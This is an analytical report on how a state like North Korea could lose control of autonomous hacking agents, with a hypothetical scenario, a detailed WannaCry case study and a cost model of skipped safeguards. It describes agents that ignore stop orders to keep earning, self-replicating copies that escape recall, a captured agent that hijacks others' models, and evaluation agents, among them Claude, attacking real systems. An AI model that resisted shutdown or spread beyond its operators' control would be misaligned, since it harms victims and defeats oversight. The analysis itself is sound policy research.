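# When a state loses control of autonomous agents it has deployed: the case of North Korea

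## What does it mean for a state to lose control of agents it deployed?

An autonomous agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a cryptocurrency wallet, to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argue in Just Security (2026), an online journal on law and security, that governments have strong incentives to build agents that carry out a hacking operation from start to finish, whereas earlier tools mainly assisted human hackers. A state that releases such agents onto computers abroad may lose the ability to direct or stop them. North Korea is the obvious example to consider because it already steals abroad for revenue, on a very large scale and under heavy sanctions. Nobody has publicly reported an accident of this kind, so the example here is hypothetical.

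In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a hacking unit in Pyongyang releases forty agents with instructions to earn cryptocurrency and pay it into the unit's wallets. The agents start on rented servers outside the country. They spend part of their earnings on more servers, and where a hosting company requires identity papers, they break into badly secured machines instead. They install another copy on each new machine. After two months, the officers estimate from the incoming payments that about three hundred copies are running. Some have broken into a bank in China, which the unit did not want to provoke, so the officers order the agents to stop. Half of the copies stop. The others continue, some because the order never reaches them and some because they rank it below the goal of earning. A week later, the officers estimate from the payments that there are three hundred copies again.

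### The terms

An operator is whoever deploys an agent and sets its goal, which in this story is the unit. The operator sends orders over a command channel to software running on other people's machines. In a simple arrangement, each copy of the agent periodically checks a server for new orders, so an order reaches only the copies that still check. Recall is the operator's ability to stop every running copy. Stopping most of them may not be enough, because one surviving copy that can copy itself may rebuild the rest.

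A safeguard is any limit, in or around an agent, on its targets, spread, lifetime or actions. One kind is a kill switch, a condition, such as a date, that stops a program as soon as it is met. A kill switch can work without the operator, and a stranger can trigger it. A security researcher did so in 2017 with WannaCry, the worm that the United States and its allies blame on North Korea.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. It can carry all it needs in one small file. An agent needs a model to do the reasoning, a machine strong enough to run the model (or a connection to one elsewhere), its tools and its goal. An agent has therefore replicated only if it has set up another working copy that can itself set up more, so a file that is copied to a new disk but never runs does not count.

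Whether anyone besides the operator can stop the agents depends largely on where their model runs. If they use a commercial model through its developer's servers, the developer can close the account. The developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it elsewhere. Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, has already set up tools to run models on its own machines, according to 24 Kanal's *Хакери Північної Кореї автоматизували свої атаки за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Reuters. Agents can also use other people's models without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a malicious agent whose instructions the security firm Symantec captured that summer. The agent looks for exposed AI models and uses them for its reasoning, at their owners' expense.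 It is designed to pursue an operator's goal through up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting machines it has already compromised.

### Who the operator would be

In North Korea the operator would most likely be a unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity* (2023) describes as the country's primary intelligence bureau and the main body behind its malicious cyber activity. The name may be out of date. In September 2025 South Korea's unification ministry presumed that Pyongyang had expanded the bureau, after North Korea first mentioned a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). The United States sanctioned the bureau in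 2015 and three hacking groups linked to it, Lazarus, Bluenoroff and Andariel, in September 2019, according to The Diplomat (2019). Such sanctions block whatever the listed person holds in the United States or with Americans, and a foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for that person risks its own access to American banks, as the Treasury's 2023 listing of three people who moved money for North Korea shows. Cryptocurrency moves without a bank, and a State Department spokesman quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026) said that the country has increasingly turned to cybercrime to get around sanctions and pay for its weapons.

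The names of the hacking groups come mostly from outsiders, and they overlap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *4.4 million attacks from North Korean IPs* (2026) gives the usual division, in which Lazarus steals from financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges, Andariel targets defence and technology, and Kimsuky gathers diplomatic and security intelligence. South Korean agencies put the whole cyber workforce at about 8,400 people in 2024. *Beyond Lazarus* (2026), by the security firms Sekoia and Kudelski Security, splits the old Lazarus label into six clusters. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters* (2026) distinguishes one of them, Famous Chollima, by its links to fake IT workers. The group that other researchers call TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, yet the FBI blames it for stealing US$6.3 billion from the exchange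 Binance in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026). *Beyond Lazarus* finds that nearly all six clusters make money, some as their main task and others to fund their own spying. A unit that has to fund itself has its own motive to keep agents running, even if its superiors would prefer to stop them.

### Four things an operator can lose

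Safety engineers commonly think of control as a loop. A controller sends commands to a process and receives information about what the process is doing, and accidents happen when either half fails. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from that tradition to AI, because people use "loss of control" for anything from a rapid self-directed escape to a slow decline of human influence. For a unit that has sent agents out to earn money, it helps to separate four losses:

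1. The operator no longer sees all the copies.
2. The operator cannot direct them, so that a new target or a new limit has no effect.
3. The operator cannot stop them.
4. The operator no longer receives the money.

Any one of these can occur without the others. For example, a copy that the unit never counted may still contact the command server each morning and receive the order to stop along with the rest. But the unit cannot confirm that this copy has stopped, because it would also hear nothing from a copy that was still running but no longer reporting.

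Direction and stopping come apart too. Agents with a built-in expiry date will halt on that date even if no new order has reached them for months. The reverse is also possible. Copies may accept a new target and still survive an order to stop, if other copies reinstall them faster than the order spreads. (The agent that Symantec found had instructions to reinfect machines, though nobody has shown it outlasting its own operators.)

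Income is the least reliable sign of control. A cryptocurrency payment requires only an address, so agents that have had no contact with Pyongyang for a year can keep paying into a wallet named in their original instructions. Freezes can also cut off income from agents that still obey. The Straits Times reports that freezes tied up roughly US$2.8 billion of the Binance haul.

Recall matters most of the four. The accident consists of uncommanded agents, which keep running although their operator can no longer direct or recall them. When the state can't see clearly what its agents are doing, the accident is hard to notice. If the state loses only the income from its agents, that is a failed investment rather than this kind of accident.

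Two examples test the distinction. In the first, the agents pay every week but would not obey an order to stop. The operator has already lost control, but its officers may not find out until they need to give that order, because superiors who judge them by revenue give them little reason to try it sooner. In the second, the operator could stop the agents but has forgotten them. The bureau dissolves the unit, its officers move to other posts, and nobody hands over the list of agents, although the credentials for giving orders are still in an archive. This is less far-fetched in North Korea than in many places. Sekoia describes constant reorganisation of the cyber units as a deliberate way to keep them competing for Kim Jong-un's favour, though it is writing about human hackers and the step to forgotten agents is an inference. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the *International AI Safety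 Report* of 2025, speaks of "passive" loss of control when people stop exercising appropriate oversight. That seems a fair name for the neglect, but the neglect can still be remedied. It becomes the accident proper when the credentials vanish or the command server lapses.

### Where a state fits in the published definitions

There is no agreed definition of AI loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, lists the lack of a common framework among the obstacles to early warning. It defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security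 and Technology (IST), uses a stricter definition, in which the AI system diverges so far from its authorized constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert undesired and unintended outcomes.

Human oversight of the forgotten agents has failed, so they meet the first half of RAND's definition. They don't meet IST's, because the operator can still stop them.

Neither text is mainly about governments that are careless in operating their own AI systems. RAND recommends that governments set criteria for detection, collect incident reports and coordinate the response. IST comes closer, warning that states with few resources and weak oversight may miss an AI system's misbehaviour for a long time, but its example is humanitarian aid distribution.

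IST's phrase "authorized constraints" is hard to apply when the operator is a hacking unit. An agent that robs an exchange on the unit's orders is under control, so "undesired" has to mean undesired by the operator. If the operator set no limit on copying, the agents can spread across a continent without violating their instructions, even as the unit loses the ability to recall them. On a strict reading, IST's definition would not count this as loss of control until an order to stop had failed.

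The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has a definition that works better. It has two dimensions: a system does not operate according to established rules or human intentions, and humans lose the ability to manage it. When safeguards are weak, the second can happen without the first. The sensible test for a state is therefore whether the body that deployed the agents can still direct or recall them. How much harm the agents do and how long the loss of control lasts are separate questions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades cases on those two scales, from deviation through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

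A state is also made up of people who may want different things. OCCRP's *U.S. and South Korea Sanction North Korean Cybercrime Bureaus* describes a chain in which the Reconnaissance General Bureau controls a Technical Reconnaissance Bureau, which has a cyber unit called the 110th Research Center. If a unit at the bottom can stop its agents but tells its superiors that it cannot, because it wants the income, the leadership has lost control of its officers, while the agents still follow the officers' orders.

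### Sabotage, escapes from tests, and shelter

Some accounts of loss of control include deliberate release. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which lists the case of an individual who "deliberately unleashes a powerful system". For a state, deliberate release is better treated separately from accidental loss of control. A government that sends agents to wreck foreign banks, and omits any means of recall so that nobody can make it call them off, has given up control on purpose. In the accidental case, the operator wanted revenue and expected to stay in control. The two could look much the same on a victim's computer, and only evidence about the operator's intentions would distinguish them.

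In an escape from a laboratory test, agents reach the outside world even though the developer never meant them to. Several such incidents occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In an Anthropic exercise, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reviews, the prompt told the model Claude that it had no internet access and set no boundaries, and Claude treated the real systems it came upon as part of the exercise. A North Korean unit would release its agents into the outside world on purpose, removing one of the barriers that a laboratory at least tries to maintain.

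A state shelters agents when it knows they are on its territory, could cut off their machines or money, and lets them run. The agents may be its own or someone else's. An accident can become shelter. If Pyongyang knew that its agents no longer obeyed it, but kept collecting the payments and refused to tell other countries how the agents worked, it would be hard to keep calling the situation just an accident.

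### No public case

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classifies the incidents so far. Agents have broken into systems and out of their confinement, but he writes that full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps near. Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, also treat a sustained loss of control over rogue cyber agents as a possibility, and IAPS, which published their work, calls it a tail risk. The agent that Symantec captured is perhaps the closest public case to this, since its makers meant it to run unattended and mine cryptocurrency. But the decoy system that caught it did not execute the attackers' tools, so its instructions are better evidence of what its makers wanted than of what it could do. Infosecurity Magazine's account does not link the agent to North Korea or suggest that its operators had lost control of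 it. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes AI that helps North Korea's hackers and fake IT workers, and reports no escaped agents.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. A unit that had lost control of its agents would have strong reasons to hide it, especially from its superiors. A company that found a copy on its servers could study what the program did and where it sent the money, but might still be unable to tell whether anyone in Pyongyang could switch it off.

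## Did North Korea lose control of WannaCry?

The nearest thing to a precedent is WannaCry, a worm that did not use AI. In May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers, locked the files on many of them and demanded a ransom for each. The United States and Britain blame North Korea. Some of the people who analysed the program think its makers had not meant to release it yet. If they are right, a North Korean unit has already lost control of self-spreading software once. The evidence for an accidental release is weaker than it first appears, but there is much better evidence that the makers had no reliable way to stop the worm.

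### A new way in for old ransomware

WannaCry combined ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, with an exploit called EternalBlue. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run a program on someone else's machine without the user clicking on anything, which is what a worm needs to spread on its own.

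A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the EternalBlue exploit and other NSA tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, though not at first for old systems such as Windows XP. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, on 15 April, according to the FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. On 9 May a security firm, RiskSense, published its own reconstruction of the exploit so that testers could check their clients' machines. Researchers at BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry probably contained at least part of the RiskSense code. The worm began spreading three days after RiskSense published, so whoever added that code had little time to do it.

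The affidavit distinguishes three versions of the ransomware, which appeared in February, in March and April, and in May 2017. All three encrypted files in nearly the same way and asked for bitcoin. Before May, however, the program could move around a network only with stolen passwords, so the attackers still had to choose their targets and break in themselves, and they reached few victims. Symantec, a security firm, found that they had used another program to install WannaCry at two or more victims, with slight changes for each.

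The May version of WannaCry spread without its operators' help. Each infected computer tried the addresses on its local network one by one. It also generated random internet addresses and, when one answered, tried the neighbouring addresses. Any machine that had the flaw WannaCry exploited and accepted the connection got a copy, which began the same search.

### Seven hours on a Friday

According to the encyclopedia article *WannaCry ransomware attack*, the outbreak began at 07:44 UTC on 12 May, and its first and worst phase ended at 15:03 UTC. In Pyongyang, then eight and a half hours ahead of UTC, this was from 16:14 to 23:33.

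Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, ended the outbreak. Writing as MalwareTech (2017), in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, he describes coming back from lunch to many reports from British hospitals. He got a sample with a friend's help, ran it, and saw that it tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain, which cost him £8.50 according to TechCentral. This was routine work for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year because malware often contacts them and their owner can count the infected machines.

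Hutchins did not know at the time that he had stopped anything. When the worm started, it tried to reach the domain he had registered. It quit if it got an answer and otherwise carried on. One of his employees at first misread the code and reported that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins settled the question by running the sample again. It did nothing when the domain was reachable, but encrypted his test machine when the domain was blocked.

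Registering the domain did not unlock any files. By then the worm had spread widely, though counts differ. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives a figure of more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. A Washington Post report carried by the Concord Monitor (2017) a month after the attack gives more than 300,000 victims in some 150 countries.

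WannaCry badly disrupted the National Health Service (NHS) in England, although the NHS was not a target. The National Audit Office found disruption at at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The worm locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported no infection, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and used pen and paper instead. The worm also infected 595 GP practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was above 19,000. Herald Scotland reported that the cancellations included 139 potential cancer referrals. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. According to the FBI affidavit, nobody reported harm to a patient, but the NHS never counted the ambulances it diverted.

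Estimates of the total cost are loose. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017) reports that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack "cost billions", which could mean anything from two billion dollars to tens of billions. The British health department did not know what the disruption had cost the NHS when the National Audit Office reported in October 2017, but a year later the department estimated the cost at about £92 million. The attackers' income is much better documented, because anyone can read the bitcoin ledger. By early August 2017 about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000 in total. Even if "billions" meant only two billion dollars, the damage was more than ten thousand times what the attackers earned.

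### The case against North Korea

The FBI argues that the same people made all three versions of WannaCry and that they belonged to Lazarus, the North Korean group that attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

The affidavit relies mostly on source code, the readable text of a program, to show that the same people wrote the different versions. Neither the FBI nor the security companies it consulted could find the source code of the earlier versions in public, and the changes in the later ones would have been difficult to make without it. The ransom notes of the second and third versions also both name "Messi" as their author. The file for the earlier note records 156 minutes of editing and the file for the later note, from May, records four, as one would expect if somebody had reused the text. Whoever moved the ransoms from these two versions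 used some of the same exchanges and the same uncommon release of the Tor browser.

The evidence linking WannaCry to Lazarus comes mainly from the February version. To disguise its traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic, that version used a data table identical to one in malware from the intrusions at Sony and several banks. Symantec found the February version on a network that also held three samples of Lazarus malware. Someone using a North Korean internet address also visited the RiskSense researcher's blog on five days between 23 April and 12 May, while the exploit code was being developed.

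The case seems strong overall, and sceptics have mostly questioned the link between the earlier versions and the worm. SecurityWeek reported during the outbreak that researchers saw a Lazarus connection in an earlier version but nothing distinctive in the new one. emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), a blog post written after the complaint became public, makes a more specific objection. The affidavit treats North Korean visits to a Microsoft technical site from 23 March as a sign that the group was following the exploit. It omits that on 8 January the Shadow Brokers had offered for sale files that the NSA knew contained the exploit. emptywheel argues that this makes other culprits far more likely than the FBI acknowledges.

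The omission undermines only the browsing evidence, which was already weak because the FBI did not know which pages the visitor had opened. Anyone else who got the exploit early would still have needed the ransomware's unpublished source code.

Governments became more confident over the course of 2017. In June an internal NSA assessment, described by the Washington Post, linked WannaCry to North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau with "moderate confidence". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had led the international investigation, also blamed Lazarus, according to the BBC's *NHS cyber-attack was 'launched from North Korea'*. Many specialists remained sceptical, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Confident North Korea Was Behind WannaCry* (2017). In *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not know what to think but was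 willing to be convinced.

The United States formally made the accusation at a press briefing on 19 December (White House, 2017) and said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan agreed. The British Foreign Office said that Lazarus was "highly likely" to be responsible, according to Fortune's *Britain Joins U.S. in Blaming North Korea for WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017). The charges against Park followed in 2018. The affidavit behind them had to show only probable cause, and a trial looked unlikely because Park was reportedly in North Korea, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). The affidavit connects him to the group mainly through his email accounts and his job at a government front company, so it is better evidence about the group than about who wrote the worm.

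North Korea denies all of this. It called the British accusation a "wicked attempt" to tighten sanctions, and a spokesperson told its state news agency that a country so devoted to its people's health would not attack a health service, according to ITPro's *NHS ransomware*.

Even if Lazarus made the worm, Pyongyang may not have ordered its release. Bossert said the government had directed the attack. He mentioned intelligence he could not share, but his public reason was that everything in North Korea happens at the leadership's direction, which is an assumption about the country rather than evidence about May 2017. Symantec's Vikram Thakur had very high confidence that people associated with Lazarus were responsible, but he told Fortune (2017) that the flaws in the code, the wide spread and the demand for bitcoin suggested they were not serving government objectives in this case. A post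 by the firm Errata Security, reprinted by Malware News, goes further and describes North Korea's hackers as outside assets who do a good deal of business for themselves.

That last picture doesn't fit Park well, since the FBI describes him as a government employee. But Thakur's doubt is reasonable, especially if hacking units have to fund themselves, as Sekoia's research suggests. A unit that needed money could have launched the worm without asking. In that case the leadership would have lost control of its officers, whether or not it also lost control of the worm.

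### The argument that it escaped

In June 2017, Jake Williams, founder of the security firm Rendition Infosec, made the best-known case that WannaCry's release was an accident. In Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, he calls the worm a "version 0.0" that its makers never intended to release. According to the article, it spread from an unpatched test machine to the public internet. Williams said he was 100 percent sure the release was unintended, but his evidence does not support that much certainty.

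He begins with the payments. Ransomware normally gives each victim, or each small group of victims, a separate bitcoin address so that the criminals can see who has paid. WannaCry used three addresses for all its victims. SecurityWeek reports that Symantec later found that the makers had intended a separate address for each victim, but a race condition (a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first) prevented it. The three addresses therefore show poor testing, but they don't show whether the makers lost control of the program during testing or launched it without testing.

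WannaCry's kill switch accepted any successful connection. Williams can see why the makers would want a kill switch, but he would expect it to require a cryptographic reply that only they could give, since North Korean programmers had used such checks before.

Hutchins thinks WannaCry checked the domain to detect analysts. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that imitates the internet, and some sandboxes answer requests even for web addresses that do not exist. A program can therefore request a nonexistent domain and quit if it gets an answer, since the answer suggests it is being studied. An existing trojan called Necurs did this with five random domains, but WannaCry's makers used one fixed domain, which anyone could buy. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security firm Sophos, Mackenzie also considers detecting analysts the likelier purpose,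 though he adds that only the makers could confirm it. If he and Hutchins are right, the check was a badly designed trick against analysts and was never meant as an emergency switch.

The timing is also a problem for Williams's account. If the makers built the switch for emergencies and the worm then got out by accident on a Friday afternoon in Pyongyang, they had more than seven hours to buy a cheap domain but did not buy it. They may not have noticed the outbreak, or may have feared leaving a trail. But it is at least as likely that they did not think of the domain as a switch, or did not want the worm to stop.

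In June 2017 the ransom money was still untouched, so the BBC suspected "a money-making scheme that got out of control". Williams gave the Washington Post a simpler explanation, that no exchange would accept money so easy to trace. On 3 August, however, somebody moved it all, and it did pass through exchanges into Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace. The ransoms from the previous version, which the attackers had installed deliberately, had also stayed put until 20 July. Apparently these attackers usually waited weeks or months before moving ransom money.

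Williams also guessed that the North Koreans had little experience with very virulent worms. He may be right, but they had some experience with worms, since the FBI affidavit describes an earlier one, Brambul, that was emailing login details from infected machines to the group's accounts by April 2015.

A milder version of the accident theory came from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future within days of the outbreak. IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'* reports that its analyst John Wetzel thought the handful of bitcoin wallets pointed to targeted attacks "going horribly wrong". Some evidence supports this theory. Earlier versions of WannaCry were targeted, and one Western intelligence agency reported finding a prototype in a non-Western bank that spring. But the worm included a routine for picking random addresses outside the victim's network, with a timer that kept changing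 the range, and a program meant for one bank would not need this. Somebody therefore intended WannaCry to spread to strangers eventually, though they may not have intended it to happen when it did.

### Release on purpose

A deliberate but careless release explains most of what is known. The group had working ransomware that it had to install by hand. From April it also had access to a published exploit that would work on fewer computers as more people installed the patch, and from 9 May code was available that made the exploit easier to use. Haste would account for the payment bug and the four-minute ransom note. This explanation does not require the ransomware to have escaped from a laboratory by accident.

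WannaCry's makers could still have been surprised. Errata Security argues that worms are always accidents in one sense, because even someone who launches a worm intentionally cannot predict its effects. This claim is weaker than Williams's but better supported. The BBC's phrase about a scheme out of control may also mean only that the worm had effects its makers did not predict.

Bossert took a different view at the December briefing. He said the attack was "meant to cause havoc and destruction" and that money was a side benefit, because anyone who wanted ransoms would have unlocked the computers of people who paid. Analysts quoted by CircleID (2017) found the attack odd for similar reasons. The program protected its encryption keys competently but lacked the victim identifier needed to return the right key.

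The race condition partly explains that gap, since the separate payment addresses would have identified the victims. According to a footnote in the affidavit, some victims recovered their files after contacting the attackers with proof of payment. ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* mentions reports that some only had to claim they had paid. So somebody was answering messages and handing out keys, which counts against pure destruction as the motive. It is also hard to see what North Korea stood to gain from havoc. Bossert himself said that people in Russia and China "took this one badly", and Pyongyang needs the goodwill of those two countries most. An analyst quoted by RUSI's *NSA, British security officials* (2017) accepted the attribution but could find no strategic logic in the attack.

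On balance, a hurried release for money seems the most likely reading and an escape from testing a real possibility. A plan to cause chaos seems the least likely of the three. The public evidence could easily shift this ranking, and several facts would help to settle it:

- **The first infections.** If they all trace back to one machine that a North Korean team used for development, the worm probably leaked. If it started from several places at once, or from networks that the group had entered earlier, somebody launched it.
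- **Early lookups of the domain.** Every run on a machine with internet access would have produced a request for the kill-switch domain. Hutchins's data, from one company's network, show the requests starting at around 8 AM UTC on 12 May. A scatter of requests in the days before would point to testing on connected machines, which is how an escape could happen.
- **The makers' own files.** A half-finished later version, with the payment bug repaired and the domain check replaced, would be good evidence for Williams.
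- **The replies to victims.** People who were ready with keys in the first hours had planned a business. People who first appeared several days later may have been making the best of an accident.
- **Messages sent that evening.** Orders to launch, or alarm at the news, would settle the matter more or less at once.

Intelligence agencies may hold some of this evidence. Bossert said that part of the American evidence was secret, and in his public account he did not explain how the United States inferred intent from the code.

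Whether WannaCry escaped or was launched deliberately matters less to the question of control than one might expect, because its makers never had a way to recall it. The worm could report back to them through the Tor network, and they eventually collected the money. But their only known way to stop new infections was a domain that anyone could buy, and Hutchins owned it from the Friday evening. If the worm escaped, they lost control of when it started, but even by launching it deliberately they would have given up control of where it went and when it would end, probably without much thought.

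### The worm after its makers

Altered copies appeared almost at once. On 14 May somebody uploaded a version without the domain check to VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. On 15 May Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a sample that checked a different domain. The company registered that domain, and soon about one infected machine a second was contacting it. The first wave was fading by then. Kaspersky, another security firm, told IBTimes UK that it had seen about 500 new attempted attacks on its customers that day, compared with six times as many in the first hour of the outbreak the previous Friday.

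The worm did not die out, however. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' machines. Mackenzie found 12,481 different files among them, and the original WannaCry accounted for only 40 of the attempts. He obtained 2,725 of the files, which made up nearly 98% of the detections, and all of them bypassed the kill switch. The edits looked like direct changes to the finished program, made without the source code, so he concluded that the worm's original makers were probably not responsible for them.

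All 2,725 also had a damaged archive where the ransomware should have been, so they could spread but not encrypt anything. The most common file was the one that had appeared on VirusTotal on 14 May 2017, and it caused 29% of all the detections.

The worm could outlast anyone's interest in it because its broken copies spread without locking files. Owners noticed locked files and cleaned their machines, but a broken copy could go unnoticed for years on an unpatched computer. Patching an infected machine did not stop it from spreading the worm, because the patch only prevents new infections. Broken copies also kept working ones off the computers they had infected, since WannaCry skips any computer that already has it.

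The original also survived in places. Jamie Hankins, who had helped Hutchins with the domain, said that the domain prevented about 60 million detonations of the ransomware in June 2019 alone. This is consistent with Sophos's 40 sightings, because an original copy that reaches the domain quits before it attacks anyone. Two years after the outbreak, stopping these copies still depended on someone maintaining the domain. A few victims were still sending ransoms to the three bitcoin addresses, although by then nobody was sending back keys.

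Sophos counted 4.3 million blocked WannaCry attempts in August 2019. Mackenzie warns against reading this as growth, since the count depends on how many customers the company has. In 2022 ITPro described detections as still high in some regions, particularly the Americas and parts of Asia, but gave no number. It is unclear how much of the worm remains today.

### What carries over to AI agents

The makers' conduct is the part of WannaCry most relevant to autonomous agents. A group that probably worked for the North Korean state, and apparently wanted money, released a self-spreading program within days of getting the code for it. The program's payment system did not work, and the group had no private way to recall it. This is one episode from 2017, and the group may have become more careful since, but the evidence of carelessness does not depend on the theory that WannaCry escaped during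 testing. A careless release requires only a deadline and the hope of income, and it is closer than a testing accident to how a unit might one day lose control of its agents.

The program itself is a much poorer guide to how an autonomous agent would behave. WannaCry followed fixed code and had no goal. It checked the domain every time it started, and it quit millions of times with no way to detect that the check was stopping it. It had one way into a machine, so one patch could block it. It could not tell which victims had paid, and a person had to edit the file to make each improvement. An agent with a command line and an instruction to earn money could try to find other ways in, identify who had paid and improve its own code, all by itself. It might also work around a condition that reliably halts a worm.

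In other respects the worm had an advantage over agents, since it needed no model and ran on any neglected Windows computer. WannaCry's spread around the world in seven hours is therefore no reason to expect the same of agents. Agents would also leave different traces. The copies of WannaCry that lasted were harmless and overlooked, but an agent that had to keep earning money would have to stay active, and each of its thefts would have a victim.

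Jim Simpson of BlackBerry told ITPro that worms had practically disappeared from modern ransomware because they got out of their operators' control too easily. After 2017, criminal gangs went back to having a person at a keyboard who could look around the victim's network and see what was happening. An AI agent can also look around and choose its next step, without a person at the keyboard. A unit that wants WannaCry's reach without spreading blindly could see agents as the solution, but they would solve the problem only as long as they kept following orders.

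## Why might North Korea release agents with weak safeguards?

A North Korean unit could release agents carelessly without wanting an accident. The argument for expecting this is that the regime needs foreign currency, further penalties would add little to those it already bears, most of the harm from escaped agents would fall on other countries, and safeguards would slow the unit down and reduce its revenue. All four premises are at least partly true, but there are serious objections, and the argument is stronger for some hacking units than for the state as a whole.

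### The four premises

Theft brings Pyongyang a great deal of foreign currency. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in 2025, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. About $1.5 billion of that came from one theft from the exchange Bybit. TRM Labs, another tracing company, estimated in May 2026 that North Korea had taken 76% of the cryptocurrency stolen so far that year. Both estimates depend on attributing each theft correctly, which is difficult, but even half as much money would matter to a country under heavy sanctions.

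The premise about penalties holds for the United States and its allies, which have already sanctioned the main hacking groups and charged some of their members. It is much weaker for China, North Korea's main trading partner, which could still apply much more pressure and might do so if the agents robbed Chinese banks.

Most of the harm would probably fall outside the country, because North Korea connects few of its own computers to the internet. WannaCry earned its makers very little and did nearly all its damage abroad. But agents that search for badly protected wallets could still steal from another North Korean unit.

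Safeguards reduce the money agents bring in. If an officer has to approve each step, the agents can work only as fast as the officer approves them. A list of permitted targets rules out some profitable ones, and an expiry date stops agents that are still making money. Testing delays release, and a flaw that the agents could exploit today may be fixed by next month.

But some controls help a unit make money. A working command channel lets the unit move its agents from poor targets to rich ones, so it has a financial reason to build that channel well. An expiry date or a limit on copying mostly protects outsiders, so a selfish unit would probably leave these out and rely on the command channel to stop its agents. It would then have no other way to stop them if the channel failed.

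### An example with numbers

Suppose that a release of agents earns $50 million and costs $5 million to prepare. There is a 20% chance that the agents escape their operator's control and do $4 billion of harm. All these numbers are invented. The operator's expected gain is:

revenue − cost − (chance of escape × harm × the operator's share of the harm)

The expected harm is 20% of $4 billion, or $800 million. An operator that bears 10% of the harm expects to lose $80 million from escapes, so on average the release costs it $35 million. An operator with the same agents and the same odds that bears only 0.5% of the harm expects to lose $4 million and comes out $41 million ahead. Economists call the part of the harm that falls on others an externality.

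An operator breaks even on the release if it bears about 5.6% of the harm, or $225 million after an escape. A few months of obstructed trade with China could plausibly cost Pyongyang more than that. So the 0.5% figure is only reasonable if the agents mostly harm countries that have already done what they can to punish North Korea, and an operator can't be sure of this without controlling where its agents go.

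By the same arithmetic, the operator might skip a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and halves the chance of escape. This reduces the total expected harm by $400 million, far more than it costs. The operator that bears 10% of the harm saves $40 million and would buy the safeguard, although it would still expect to lose $5 million and so should not release the agents at all. The operator that bears 0.5% saves only $2 million, so it would release the agents without the safeguard.

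These calculations assume that the operator is a single actor that cares only about average outcomes. A government that especially fears a rare disaster would want a larger gain before it took the risk. An officer inside a hacking unit faces different rewards and punishments than the state does, and this difference matters more than the exact numbers.

### What North Korea already does with AI

The best public overview is Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October. Microsoft graded eight groups' use of AI as emerging, expanding, accelerating or operationalized. IntelFusions' security briefing, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), reports that Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet are at the top stage, operationalized, which means that they use AI throughout their work. ("Sleet" is Microsoft's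 label for North Korean groups.) Four others are accelerating, one is expanding, and none is emerging. IntelFusions equates Jade Sleet with TraderTraitor, the group that the FBI blames for the Binance theft.

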